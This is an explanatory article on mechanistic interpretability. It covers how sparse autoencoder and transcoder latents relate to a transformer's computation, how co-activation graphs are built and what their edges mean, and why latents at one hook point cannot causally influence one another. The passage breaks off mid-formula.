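# Co-activation and causal interaction between sparse autoencoder latents

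## Sparse autoencoder latents and the order of computation in a transformer

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one, most often a language model. Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes between input and output. A single number in an activation rarely means anything a person could name, because a model tends to spread each concept over many numbers and use each number for many concepts. The autoencoder rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a set of thousands or millions. Each vector belongs to one unit, called a latent, whose value is the vector's weight in the sum. Many papers call this unit a feature. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the algorithms inside neural networks, use latents as units of analysis because many of them respond to something nameable,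 such as a plural subject or a surname.

Dozens of latents may be non-zero on a single token (a word or a piece of a word), and researchers draw graphs to make sense of them. A co-occurrence graph joins latents that tend to fire on the same tokens, and a circuit graph joins two latents when one affects the other. The conclusions that either graph can support depend on what the model computes, in which order, and whether the latents take part in that computation.

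### Layers and the residual stream

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each input token into a vector, called an embedding, which has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. For example, an attention head working at the tenth token weights the first ten tokens by relevance and copies a linear function of their vectors into the tenth. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce values for a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each value, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size.

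Both parts add their output to the vector they started from instead of replacing it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write a layer as two additions. With x(L, t) for the vector that enters layer L at position t, and h(L, t) for the same vector halfway through the layer, these are

h(L, t) = x(L, t) + attention(x(L, 1), …, x(L, t))

x(L+1, t) = h(L, t) + MLP(h(L, t))

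Applying the two lines repeatedly gives x(L, t) as the token's embedding plus everything that earlier attention heads and MLPs have added at position t. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back through another. A rescaling step before each read complicates the algebra a little but doesn't change the order of computation. Whatever layer 3 adds is still present at layer 30 unless something in between subtracts it. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at each position into a score for every possible next token.

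### An activation as a sum of latents

An autoencoder takes its activations from one place in the model, the hook point, which may be a layer's residual stream, its attention output or its MLP output. Let x be the activation at the hook point for one token. The autoencoder splits it as

x = Σᵢ aᵢ dᵢ + b + ε

The sum runs over the dictionary, meaning all the latents of one trained autoencoder. The vector dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, and it is what the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The vector b is the same for every token. The error term ε is whatever part of x the rest of the formula fails to reproduce. The weight aᵢ is the latent's activation, and the autoencoder computes it from x itself:

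aᵢ = σ(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the encoder direction, cᵢ is a constant (the bias), and σ is an activation function that sets low scores to zero. The dot product eᵢ · x is large when x points along eᵢ, so the encoder direction determines when a latent fires and how strongly, while the decoder direction determines what it contributes when it fires. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) initializes the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, but the two directions are separate vectors and can diverge during training.

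We can learn something about a latent from its encoder direction alone, without running the model on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues took the encoder direction of one latent at the first MLP of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, and computed its dot product with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest dot products were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are all endings of European surnames, mostly Polish.

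Sparsity means that on any one token nearly all the aᵢ are zero. The dictionary itself is far larger than the activation it describes. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used 64 latents for every entry of the activation vector, and Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4. The usual training loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(a)

where x̂ is the reconstruction (the formula for x without ε), S is a penalty that grows as more latents fire or as they fire harder, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The two terms pull against each other. For a given training method and dictionary size, as Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *Jumping Ahead*, more sparsity typically costs accuracy of reconstruction. The error term therefore does not go away in practice. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M,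 a small open model, it accounted for 1–15% of the variance of x.

This loss also does not depend on what later layers do with x. The autoencoder learns latents that help reconstruct activations, but it could reconstruct most of an activation and still miss the small part that the model's next step depends on. Whether the model uses what a latent describes has to be tested separately.

Sparse autoencoders commonly use one of three activation functions. ReLU sets negative scores to zero and keeps positive ones unchanged. JumpReLU learns a positive threshold for each latent, sets scores below it to zero, and keeps higher scores unchanged. TopK keeps the k highest scores on a token and sets the rest to zero. The choice can affect counts of which latents fire together. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a toy model to show how a ReLU latent can have small positive scores on tokens where its concept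 is absent, and how a threshold removes them. Under TopK, whether a latent fires depends on the other latents' scores on the same token, so competition for the k places also affects the counts.

### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its own input, so its latents describe an activation but not any step of the model's computation. A transcoder uses the same formulas but learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, h(L, t). Its reconstruction loss is ‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖², where TC(h) is the transcoder's output. A trained transcoder can therefore replace the MLP, using a few active latents in place of thousands of neurons.

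Suppose one autoencoder describes the residual stream before an MLP and another describes it afterwards. To learn how a latent in the first affects a latent in the second, a researcher has to trace the effect through all the MLP's neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the result changes from input to input. A transcoder simplifies this by replacing the neurons with its own latents.

Transcoder latents seem about as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoder latents. Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled 50 random latents from a transcoder with 50 from an autoencoder, both trained at layer 15 of Pythia-410M, and judged them without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the autoencoder latents. The samples were small and the researchers did the judging themselves, so this result supports only rough parity.

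Transcoders can be per-layer or cross-layer. A per-layer transcoder approximates one MLP; those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 latents each. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

### One forward pass as a causal graph

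A forward pass is one run of the model from input tokens to output scores. Its calculations follow a fixed sequence and involve no randomness, which makes it unusually well suited to causal analysis. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) treat a neural network as a deterministic causal model, which is a set of variables and a function, called a mechanism, that computes each variable from the others. They call a variable Y a parent of X if, for some setting of all the other variables, changing Y alone changes the value that X's mechanism returns. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to each of its children.

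For a transformer, the arrows follow from the two layer equations. The vector at position t and layer L depends only on the vectors at positions 1 to t of layer L−1. On a grid with positions running left to right and layers running bottom to top, every arrow points straight up or up and to the right. A change to the stream at position 7 as it enters layer 10 can alter layer 11 and above, at position 7 and beyond. It cannot alter layer 9, position 6, or the stream entering layer 10 at position 8. When generating text, the model feeds each new token back in at the bottom of the grid, so late layers can influence early ones, but only at a later position.

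Within a layer, the order of computation depends on the architecture. In the equations above, the MLP's input already includes the attention output. The Pythia models run attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input, so a layer's attention output does not affect that layer's MLP.

Researchers ask a causal question about such a graph by changing one variable and observing the effects. The standard notation is the do-operator, from the causal inference literature. The expression do(a = 0) means replacing the mechanism that normally computes a with the constant 0 and leaving all other mechanisms unchanged. For a latent, this means setting aᵢ to zero, rerunning the later layers, and comparing the outputs. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a model should prefer "is" to "are" after "The teacher", and the difference between the two words' log probabilities measures this preference.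 If intervening on a unit changes this difference substantially, the unit matters to the choice on that input.

Selecting the tokens on which a latent is zero is different from setting the latent to zero. The selected tokens will differ from the rest in many other ways, any of which could explain a difference in the outputs. The intervention do(aᵢ = 0) keeps the input the same and changes only the latent's value. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and set every variable in a network exactly, which gives them an advantage over those who study weather, brains or economies.

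### From readout to node

The do-operator must be applied to a variable that the model uses, and a latent is not initially such a variable. When a researcher runs an autoencoder on a model's activations and stores the results, the autoencoder computes the aᵢ from x, but the model's later layers still use x itself. The latents therefore have parents in the causal graph but no children in the model, and setting a stored aᵢ to zero would not change any later layer.

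To make the latents part of the computation, Marks and colleagues replace x at the hook point with its decomposition, Σᵢ aᵢ dᵢ + b + ε, during the forward pass. This sum equals x, so the output does not change. But the later layers now take their input from the aᵢ and ε, each of which is a node that a researcher can set.

For example, suppose x = (2.1, 0.9), with decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1), activations a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1, and b = 0. The reconstruction is (2, 1) and the error term is (0.1, −0.1). Setting a₁ to zero sends x − a₁d₁ = (0.1, 0.9) to the next layer. Setting a latent's activation to zero or to its average, usually called ablating the latent, therefore subtracts a multiple of its decoder direction from the stream.

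The error term has to keep its old value during the ablation. If the code recomputes it as x minus the new reconstruction, it becomes (2.1, −0.1), the sum returns to (2.1, 0.9), and the ablation has no effect. Marks and colleagues describe the same problem for gradients, where the obvious way of coding ε gives every latent a gradient of exactly zero. They avoid it by treating ε as a constant when computing the latents' gradients.

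Leaving out the error term simplifies the graph, but the model it describes performs worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4 with the reconstruction from their 16-million-latent autoencoder, without the error term, the loss rose to the level they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the increase in loss with the increase from setting the whole activation to zero. A high score on this measure is easy to get, because zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions.

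Transcoders replace the MLPs in the model's computation. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of their test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easy cases. To study a single prompt, they add error terms that make up the difference, along with some further adjustments, so that the outputs match the original model's exactly.

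With an error term to absorb the remainder, any dictionary reproduces x exactly, even one with random directions, so an exact match is weak evidence that the latents matter to the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that equal outputs do not guarantee that their rewritten model uses the same mechanisms as the original. Substitution makes it possible to experiment on a latent, and the result of that experiment is evidence about whether the latent matters.

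Researchers can check whether two latents fire together from stored activations, without inserting the autoencoder into the model's forward pass. To find out whether changing one latent changes the other, they have to make the first latent part of the model's computation, intervene on it, and rerun whatever comes after it.

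## Co-activation and the graphs drawn from it

Two latents co-activate when they fire on the same piece of text, and a co-occurrence graph connects the pairs that co-activate strongly. Which pairs qualify depends on choices such as how active a latent must be to count as firing and how much text counts as one piece. These choices usually aren't visible in the finished graph.

### Scoring a pair of latents

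The simplest definition uses only whether a latent fires. Let zᵢ(t) be 1 if the activation of latent i on token t is above some threshold, and 0 otherwise. The number of tokens on which latents i and j both fire is

nᵢⱼ = Σₜ zᵢ(t) zⱼ(t)

and nᵢᵢ is the number of tokens on which i fires at all. The other common definition keeps the strength of each firing:

Dᵢⱼ = Σₜ aᵢ(t) aⱼ(t)

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses a matrix of this second kind to measure how varied a dictionary's combinations of latents are. The two definitions can rank pairs differently, because a few tokens with very high activations can give a large D to two latents that rarely fire together.

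Raw co-activation counts tend to be higher for common latents, which often fire on the same token by chance. If latents i and j fired independently, they would both fire on a fraction p(i)p(j) of tokens, where p(i) is the fraction on which latent i fires. Suppose that in a million tokens latent i fires on 10,000 and latent j on 2,000. If they were independent, we would expect 20 joint firings. If we count 1,000, the pair co-activates at fifty times the chance rate.

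Many graphs use the Jaccard score instead, which is the number of tokens where both latents fire divided by the number where either does:

Jᵢⱼ = nᵢⱼ / (nᵢᵢ + nⱼⱼ − nᵢⱼ)

The Jaccard score for our pair is 1,000/11,000, or about 0.09. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it keeps a very common latent from having a strong edge to every rare latent it fires with. But it doesn't correct for how often two latents would fire together by chance. Two latents that each fire on a random half of all tokens, independently of each other, have a Jaccard score of 1/3, well above our pair's. A thick edge in a Jaccard graph may therefore only mean that both latents are common. The phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two zero-one variables, is 0 for the two random latents and about 0.22 for our pair.

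### Clusters in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2b

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024) built graphs of this kind in *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, using residual-stream dictionaries for GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2b, an open Google model. For layer 8 of GPT-2 small, they used seven dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 49,152 latents, to see how co-activation changes with dictionary size.

They recorded which latents fired on each token, in batches of 4,096 tokens. For GPT-2 small, they counted a latent as firing only if its activation exceeded 1.5, to reduce noise. They then counted how often each pair of latents fired on the same token and converted the counts to Jaccard scores. The resulting graph had a very large number of weak edges, so they removed every edge below a cutoff, using binary search to find one that left at most 200 latents in the largest connected subgraph. This left many separate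 subgraphs. They studied those with two or more latents as clusters, and they call a latent with no remaining edges isolated.

Most latents were isolated, but this is weaker evidence of independence than it may seem, because Clarke and colleagues chose the cutoff to limit subgraph size, not by comparing co-activation with chance. A limit of 500 would have left fewer latents isolated. Their separate comparison with p(i)p(j), the rate expected under independence, is more informative. Many pairs co-activated less often than this rate and some more often. Pairs above chance became less common as the dictionaries grew.

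Several of the clusters are easy to interpret. One, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. One of its latents fires in all of these phrases, another fires in "some of", and another in "all of". The last two fire together on intermediate phrases, and their relative strength follows the quantity, with the "some of" latent stronger on "many of" and weaker on "almost all of". Clarke and colleagues call this composition.

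Clarke and colleagues attribute other clusters to ambiguity. Five latents at layer 8 of GPT-2 small cover different uses of "how", including questions ("How did you guys meet?") and statements of degree ("how difficult this issue is"). When the text could be either, as in "how I train you", the activation splits between latents. They suggest that the split may represent the model's uncertainty about the meaning.

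Examining a cluster can also correct the interpretation of a single latent. One latent in layer 0 of GPT-2 small looks like a second "Tuesday" latent when inspected alone. But it belongs to a cluster with one latent for each day of the week, and in combination with those latents, it indicates a day name with no space before it.

These cases show what a cluster can contain, but not how often clusters are this clear. Clarke and colleagues looked through plots of Gemma-2-2b clusters with five to seven latents to find interpretable ones, and report that clusters in that model tend to be less interpretable than those in GPT-2 small. They also warn that some composition may come from the dictionary. A small dictionary might need separate "red" and "circle" latents where a larger one has a single "red circle" latent, and the model could be the same in both cases.

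The graphs also miss latents that seem to belong. In GPT-2 small, a cluster for months lacks the latent for May, which is in the dictionary but isolated. A cluster for number words at layer 0 of Gemma-2-2b covers "two" to "ten" but not "one". To check whether their clustering had failed, Clarke and colleagues built a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's raw activations, to detect number words from one to ten. The latent for "one" matched the probe's direction more closely than any other latent in the dictionary, but it rarely fires together with the other number latents. A missing edge is therefore poor evidence that two latents have unrelated meanings.

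### Graphs over longer pieces of text

Co-activation can be measured over units of text larger than a token. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on embeddings of about 425,000 astronomy and computer science abstracts. Each embedding is a single vector for a whole abstract, so they counted two latents as co-occurring when both were active on the same abstract.

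Their graph is meant to find families of latents, each with one broad concept and several narrower ones. They first restricted it to latents whose activations a language model could predict well from a short description. For each pair, they divided the joint count by the number of abstracts on which one of the two latents fires, and dropped results below 0.1. From the remaining edges they kept a maximum spanning tree, which connects the latents through their strongest edges without loops. They then pointed each edge from the more frequent latent to the less frequent one.

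If the families are real hierarchies, the narrow latents should co-occur with the broad one much more than with each other. In the six dictionaries that O'Neill and colleagues analyzed, the ratio of these two co-occurrence rates ranged from 1.2 to 11.8, so some dictionaries have a clear hierarchy and one has almost none. The arrows in these graphs show only which latent fires more often, not whether one influences the other.

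Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for much larger groups. They used a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b and ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large public text collection, through the model. A latent counted as firing if its activation was above 1, and two latents counted as co-occurring if both fired in the same 256-token block. They then used spectral clustering, a standard method for dividing a graph into a chosen number of groups, to sort the latents into what they call lobes, after those of the brain. With two groups, one lobe was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose lobe split roughly into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers.

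Li and colleagues also found that latents in the same lobe tend to have similar decoder directions. When they clustered the latents again by direction alone, the agreement between the two clusterings was 954 standard deviations above what shuffled labels gave, too high to be a coincidence. They say they have not explained why the latents are arranged this way.

Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) built a more recent graph in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*. They ran a biology textbook through a model and kept only latents that responded to biology, using history and geology textbooks for contrast. They counted a latent as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there exceeded that latent's own threshold. They then computed Jaccard scores over sentences, paragraphs, subchapters and chapters. In the sentence-level graph, material from the same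 chapter appears in the same region. Some of this grouping may come from the filter because, as they acknowledge, it uses information about which chapters a latent fires in.

| Graph | When a latent counts as present | Unit of text | Score | What remains in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues | Activation above 1.5 (GPT-2 small) | Token | Jaccard | Edges above a cutoff that limits subgraphs to 200 latents |
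| O'Neill and colleagues | Among the k active latents | Abstract | Joint count divided by one latent's count | A spanning tree of edges above 0.1 |
| Li and colleagues | Activation above 1 | Block of 256 tokens | Phi and four others | Two or three groups of latents |
| Winnicki and colleagues | Strongest activation above the latent's own threshold | Sentence up to chapter | Jaccard | Each latent's strongest neighbors |

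The edges in a co-activation graph depend heavily on the unit of text used to count co-activation. If one latent fires only on opening brackets and another only on the word "return", they never fire on the same token, so they would have no edge in a token-level graph, but they could have a strong one in a graph over blocks of code.

### How the threshold and the corpus decide the edges

The firing threshold affects which edges appear in the graph and how strong they are. Suppose that over five tokens, latent i has activations 6, 5, 1, 0, 1 and latent j has activations 0, 1, 1, 5, 1. If any positive activation counts as firing, they fire together on three of the five tokens and their Jaccard score is 0.6. With a threshold of 1.5, latent i fires only on the first two tokens and latent j only on the fourth, so the edge disappears. A higher threshold can also strengthen an edge by removing weak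 firings that the two latents don't share.

The clusters also depend on the score and the clustering method. Li and colleagues found the lobe for code and mathematics with all five scores they tried, but the other boundaries changed with the score. *ISBC* (2026) clusters a related kind of graph, whose nodes are the bits of a sparse binary code for texts. The same 43 edges give two communities when one setting of the clustering algorithm is 0.5 and four when it is 2. Settings between 0.75 and 1.25 give three, so that result is fairly stable, but the counts don't establish that three is the correct number.

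Whether two latents co-activate more often than chance can depend on the corpus. Suppose two latents fire only on computer code. Each fires on 10% of code tokens, independently of the other, so both fire on 1% of them. In a corpus containing only code, this is the chance rate. If code is only a tenth of the corpus, each latent fires on 1% of all tokens. Independence then predicts that both fire on 0.01% of tokens, but they actually do so on 0.1%. The same two latents now co-activate at ten times the chance rate.

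The Jaccard score is about 0.05 in both corpora because it ignores tokens on which neither latent fires. The score does change when added text activates one latent without the other. For example, the edge between a latent for the word "cell" and a latent for biology might be strong in a biology textbook and weaken after we add crime novels.

A single token can reshape a graph. In Gemma-2-2b, Clarke and colleagues found that latents co-occurred strongly on the special token that marks the start of a text. Their binary search then returned a very high cutoff, so they had to exclude special tokens and count again.

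The wording around a token also changes which latents fire on it. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, built 200 series of phrases by adding up to five adjectives to a noun, and compared the latents active on the noun itself. The set of active latents changed in ways that did not match people's judgments of how much the concept had changed. Co-activation graphs built from plain noun phrases and from richly described objects could therefore have different edges for the same nouns.

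The nodes depend on how the dictionary was trained. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares dictionaries that differ only in their random starting point. Even among nine such dictionaries, about 35% of latents appear in only one. The training objective also matters. *MetaSAEs* (2026) reports that penalizing latents that other latents can reconstruct gives a dictionary with lower phi coefficients but somewhat less accurate reconstruction.

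### What an edge records

An edge in a co-occurrence graph summarizes how often two latents fire together over a corpus. The count of i with j equals the count of j with i, so the edge has no direction unless the researcher adds one by another rule, as O'Neill and colleagues did with frequency. The edge also does not identify a mechanism, since two latents may fire together because something earlier in the model drives both. A count made from stored activations also cannot show whether either latent affects the model's output.

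Some of this work uses language that implies more than co-activation. Li and colleagues call their lobes "functional", but they define functional similarity as a tendency to fire together within a document, so the word refers only to co-activation. Clarke and colleagues describe clusters as "functional units that are interpreted as a whole". They show that a cluster's joint activations follow differences in meaning, which supports interpreting the latents together but doesn't show that the model uses them together. Winnicki and colleagues separate the question of which latents fire together from how they affect one another, and draw a separate directed graph from a transcoder to study how latents at one layer might support latents at the next.

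Clarke and colleagues leave the relation between co-occurrence and causal mediation (one variable passing on another's effect) to future work, but they sketch how the two might connect. A model that classifies fruit might have latents for "plum", "peach", "grape", "fleshy fruit" and "large pit". The plum and peach latents would co-occur with both "fleshy fruit" and "large pit", and the grape latent only with "fleshy fruit". Clarke and colleagues propose that such nesting could reveal the rules of a classifying circuit. But the nesting follows from facts about fruit, so a model that looked up "plum", "fleshy fruit" and "large pit" separately, without using any of them to work out the others, would produce the same graph.

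## Causal influence between latents, and why those of one dictionary have none on each other

When researchers say that two latents interact, they may mean that one changes the other's activation. They may also mean that ablating both changes the output by more or less than the sum of the changes from ablating each alone. Some use the word for the way a dictionary reconstructs an activation. Two latents may interact in one of these senses but not in the others.

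### Direct and mediated influence

The causal influence of latent i on latent j is the change in aⱼ when a researcher sets aᵢ to a new value and reruns whatever comes after it. For an ablation, it is

aⱼ − aⱼ[do(aᵢ = 0)]

where the first term comes from the original run.

Suppose latent i belongs to a dictionary at layer 5 and latent j to one at layer 10. When i fires, it adds aᵢdᵢ to the residual stream, and j's encoder reads what remains of that vector at layer 10. This is direct influence. Influence is mediated when the attention heads and MLPs in between read aᵢdᵢ and j's encoder reads what they write in response. The two can oppose each other. If i raises j's score by 2 directly, and an MLP at layer 7 responds to i by lowering j's score by 1.5, then ablating i lowers the score by only 0.5.

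*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) illustrates such opposition with a contraceptive pill that may cause thrombosis but also prevents pregnancies, which can themselves cause thrombosis. An ordinary experiment measures the pill's total effect, because it lets everything the pill affects change. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter also has to hold intermediate variables, such as pregnancy, fixed. Pearl distinguishes the controlled direct effect, which holds them at values the experimenter picks, from the natural direct effect, which holds them at the values they would have had without the pill.

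In a nonlinear system, the natural and controlled direct effects can differ. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. If we hold aspirin at its untreated level, which is none, the treatment's natural direct effect is zero. If we fix aspirin at a normal dose, the treatment works, so its controlled direct effect is not zero. The same can happen with latents because they have thresholds. When other contributions keep latent j's score far below its threshold, removing latent i's contribution leaves j's activation aⱼ at zero. With different values in the layers between them, the same removal might switch j off.

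The direct and mediated parts don't have to add up to the total either. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) write the total effect as the sum of a pure direct effect, a pure indirect effect and an interaction between them. If aspirin alone does nothing for Pearl's patient, the first two are zero and the interaction is the whole effect.

Marks and colleagues need this separation in sparse feature circuits for edges between the residual streams of neighboring layers. They subtract the part of an effect that passes through the attention and MLP nodes in between, so the edge covers only the rest. They estimate these effects from gradients.

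### Effects on the output, alone and together

Latent i may affect the output without affecting latent j, or affect j without affecting the output.

The size of an effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ran two experiments on attention heads, using pairs of a normal prompt and an altered one. One experiment replaced a head's activation in the normal run with its value from the altered run, and the other did the reverse. If a head's contribution were just added to everything else, both experiments would rank the heads in the same order. The rank correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differed in a single word, but as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium for completing a sentence with the right person's name, where the prompts differed more.

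For two latents, write Δᵢ for the drop in an output score when we ablate latent i alone, Δⱼ for the drop when we ablate j alone, and Δᵢⱼ for the drop when we ablate both. The interaction effect is

Iᵢⱼ = Δᵢⱼ − Δᵢ − Δⱼ

which is the definition that Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use for attention heads. Suppose the output score is 4, ablating either latent leaves it at 4, and ablating both brings it to 0. Then Δᵢ and Δⱼ are 0, Δᵢⱼ is 4, and the interaction effect is 4. Neither latent matters alone, and together they account for the whole score.

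One neuron in a later layer is enough to produce this result. Let both latents have an activation of 1, and let the output score be

4 − ReLU(4 − 4aᵢ − 4aⱼ)

Either latent alone is enough to keep the ReLU at zero, so the score stays at 4 unless both are removed. The two latents jointly determine the output here, although changing one never changes the other.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, name such patterns after logic gates. An OR gate needs at least one of its inputs, an AND gate needs all of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. With an output score of 4 in the intact model, the three give:

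| Gate | Score without i | Score without j | Score without both | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADDER | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| OR | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Ablating one latent at a time would make both inputs of the AND gate look essential and both inputs of the OR gate look irrelevant. Chen and colleagues prove that methods that remove parts from the intact model cannot recover complete OR gates. In their experiments, OR gates typically connect backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often connect paths that perform different necessary functions.

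GPT-2 small has a well-known case of backup. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads help write that name, and the model's score for "Mary" exceeds its score for "John" by 2.57. Gong and colleagues report that ablating the three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Ablating more heads can even do less damage. On a version of this task, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowers the margin by 3.68 on average, less than ablating only the 26 heads of the known circuit.

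*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) suggests thinking of such backups as OR gates. The comparison omits the ablated component's influence on a dormant backup, which becomes active in response to the ablation. This influence is in addition to any interaction between the two components in the layers that read them both. Two latents of one dictionary can interact in such layers but can't influence each other.

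### Why latents at one hook point cannot influence each other

In the encoder's formula, σ(eⱼ · x + cⱼ), only x, the model's activation at the hook point, varies with the text. This holds for every latent in the dictionary. (TopK adds a comparison between latents, which the objections below take up.)

The activations at one hook point do not depend on each other within a forward pass. Residual-stream vectors affect only vectors at higher layers, so those at the same layer don't affect each other. A transformer can therefore compute a layer's vectors for many positions at once, as it does when it reads a prompt. One layer's attention outputs don't depend on each other either, because its heads read only the residual stream that enters the layer. The same is true of its MLP outputs, because the MLP processes each position separately.

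Setting aᵢ at position 3 changes the vector that the later layers receive at position 3. It leaves x at the hook point unchanged at every position, so it cannot change aⱼ. Under Pearl's definition, one variable has a controlled direct effect on another if changing the first alone changes the second at some setting of the remaining variables. No such setting exists for two latents at one hook point. Mediated influence is also impossible, because every path from aᵢ leads to later layers and none returns to the hook point. The influence is therefore exactly zero on every text, however often the two latents fire together.

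Marks and colleagues use this independence to save computation. Their more accurate method for estimating effects can process many nodes in parallel if none is downstream of another; otherwise it has to process them in sequence. They draw edges only between different hook points.

The argument applies only to latents that share a hook point, and latents trained together do not always share one. Each of Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoders is a single dictionary whose latents read the residual stream at many different layers, so a latent that reads at layer 3 can influence one that reads at layer 9. If one trained autoencoder is used at two layers, each latent has an activation at each layer, and the earlier activations can influence the later ones.

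### Competition, overlap and generated text

The argument also holds for TopK dictionaries, although their latents seem to affect each other because only the k highest-scoring ones can fire. Suppose k is 2 and three latents score 9, 7 and 6. The latent scoring 6 stays at zero, but it would fire if the highest score dropped to 5. This selection is a step in the encoder's calculation, and the language model has no part in it. The intervention do(aᵢ = 0) changes an activation after the selection, so it doesn't affect which other latents were selected. Changing a score before the selection is a different intervention, and it shows how the encoder selects latents. In an ordinary run, the score of 9 can only drop if x changes, and x then causes all the resulting changes in the dictionary.

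A more common source of confusion is re-encoding. A researcher deletes aᵢdᵢ from the activation, runs the encoder on the result, and finds that latent j has changed. Its new score is

eⱼ · (x − aᵢdᵢ) + cⱼ

which differs from the old one by aᵢ(eⱼ · dᵢ). If eⱼ · dᵢ = 0.3 and aᵢ = 10, j's score drops by 3. A ReLU latent that had an activation of 2 would now be at zero, and it would be easy to conclude that i had been keeping it active. If eⱼ · dᵢ were negative, deleting i would raise j's score, which would look like the end of a suppression.

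The number 0.3 measures the overlap between the two directions. It depends only on the dictionary's weights, so it can be computed without running the language model. Some overlap is unavoidable in a dictionary with many more directions than the activation has entries. The later layers receive x − aᵢdᵢ whether or not anyone re-encodes it, so re-encoding changes our description of the vector but nothing in the model. A later neuron whose input weights point along eⱼ does receive 3 less than before, but this loss is already part of the effect of ablating i. Counting it again as influence on j would attribute it to a step that the model does not perform.

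*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) avoids the problem by subtracting the latent's contribution from the residual stream once and leaving every other component untouched. Any later change must therefore come from removing that contribution.

Generated text is a narrow exception, because a latent at one position can influence latents of the same dictionary at later positions by changing the next word. Suppose ablating latent i at position 7 makes the model write "nurse" instead of "doctor". Different latents, including some from i's dictionary, will then fire at position 8.

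All of this influence passes through the word the model writes. The activation at position 8 and the same hook point depends on the text so far and on the calculations before the hook point, where the ablation changed nothing. If the model writes "doctor" despite the ablation, every latent of the dictionary has the same activation at position 8 as it would without the ablation. The co-occurrence graphs described earlier come from existing text, such as web documents and a textbook. The model doesn't choose the next word in such text, so the latents can't influence each other this way.

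A latent can influence another latent in the same layer if their dictionaries are at different hook points and the first hook point feeds into the second. In GPT-2, for example, a latent in a dictionary for layer 5's attention output can influence a latent in a dictionary for layer 5's MLP output. In the Pythia models it cannot, because attention and the MLP run in parallel. In both GPT-2 and Pythia, latents of either dictionary can influence latents of the residual stream after the layer. These cases don't contradict the argument, which applies only to latents at the same hook point.

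### Edges of a co-occurrence graph and interaction downstream

An edge in a co-occurrence graph drawn from a single hook point therefore never represents a causal effect, direct or mediated, of one latent on another. Clarke and colleagues' latents for "some of" and "all of" fire together on "many of", but neither makes the other fire. The encoder computes both from the same activation, so the reason they fire together must lie earlier in the model (shared causes are the usual candidate) or in the dictionary itself. Li and colleagues count co-occurrence over longer pieces of text, but the resulting edges aren't causal either, because latents at one hook point don't influence each other across tokens.

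The two latents may still interact in a later computation. Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive a formula for the interaction between a component and everything that bypasses it. The same algebra applies to two latents at one hook point. If the output score is a smooth function of x, their interaction effect on one token has the size

|aᵢ aⱼ dᵢᵀ H dⱼ|

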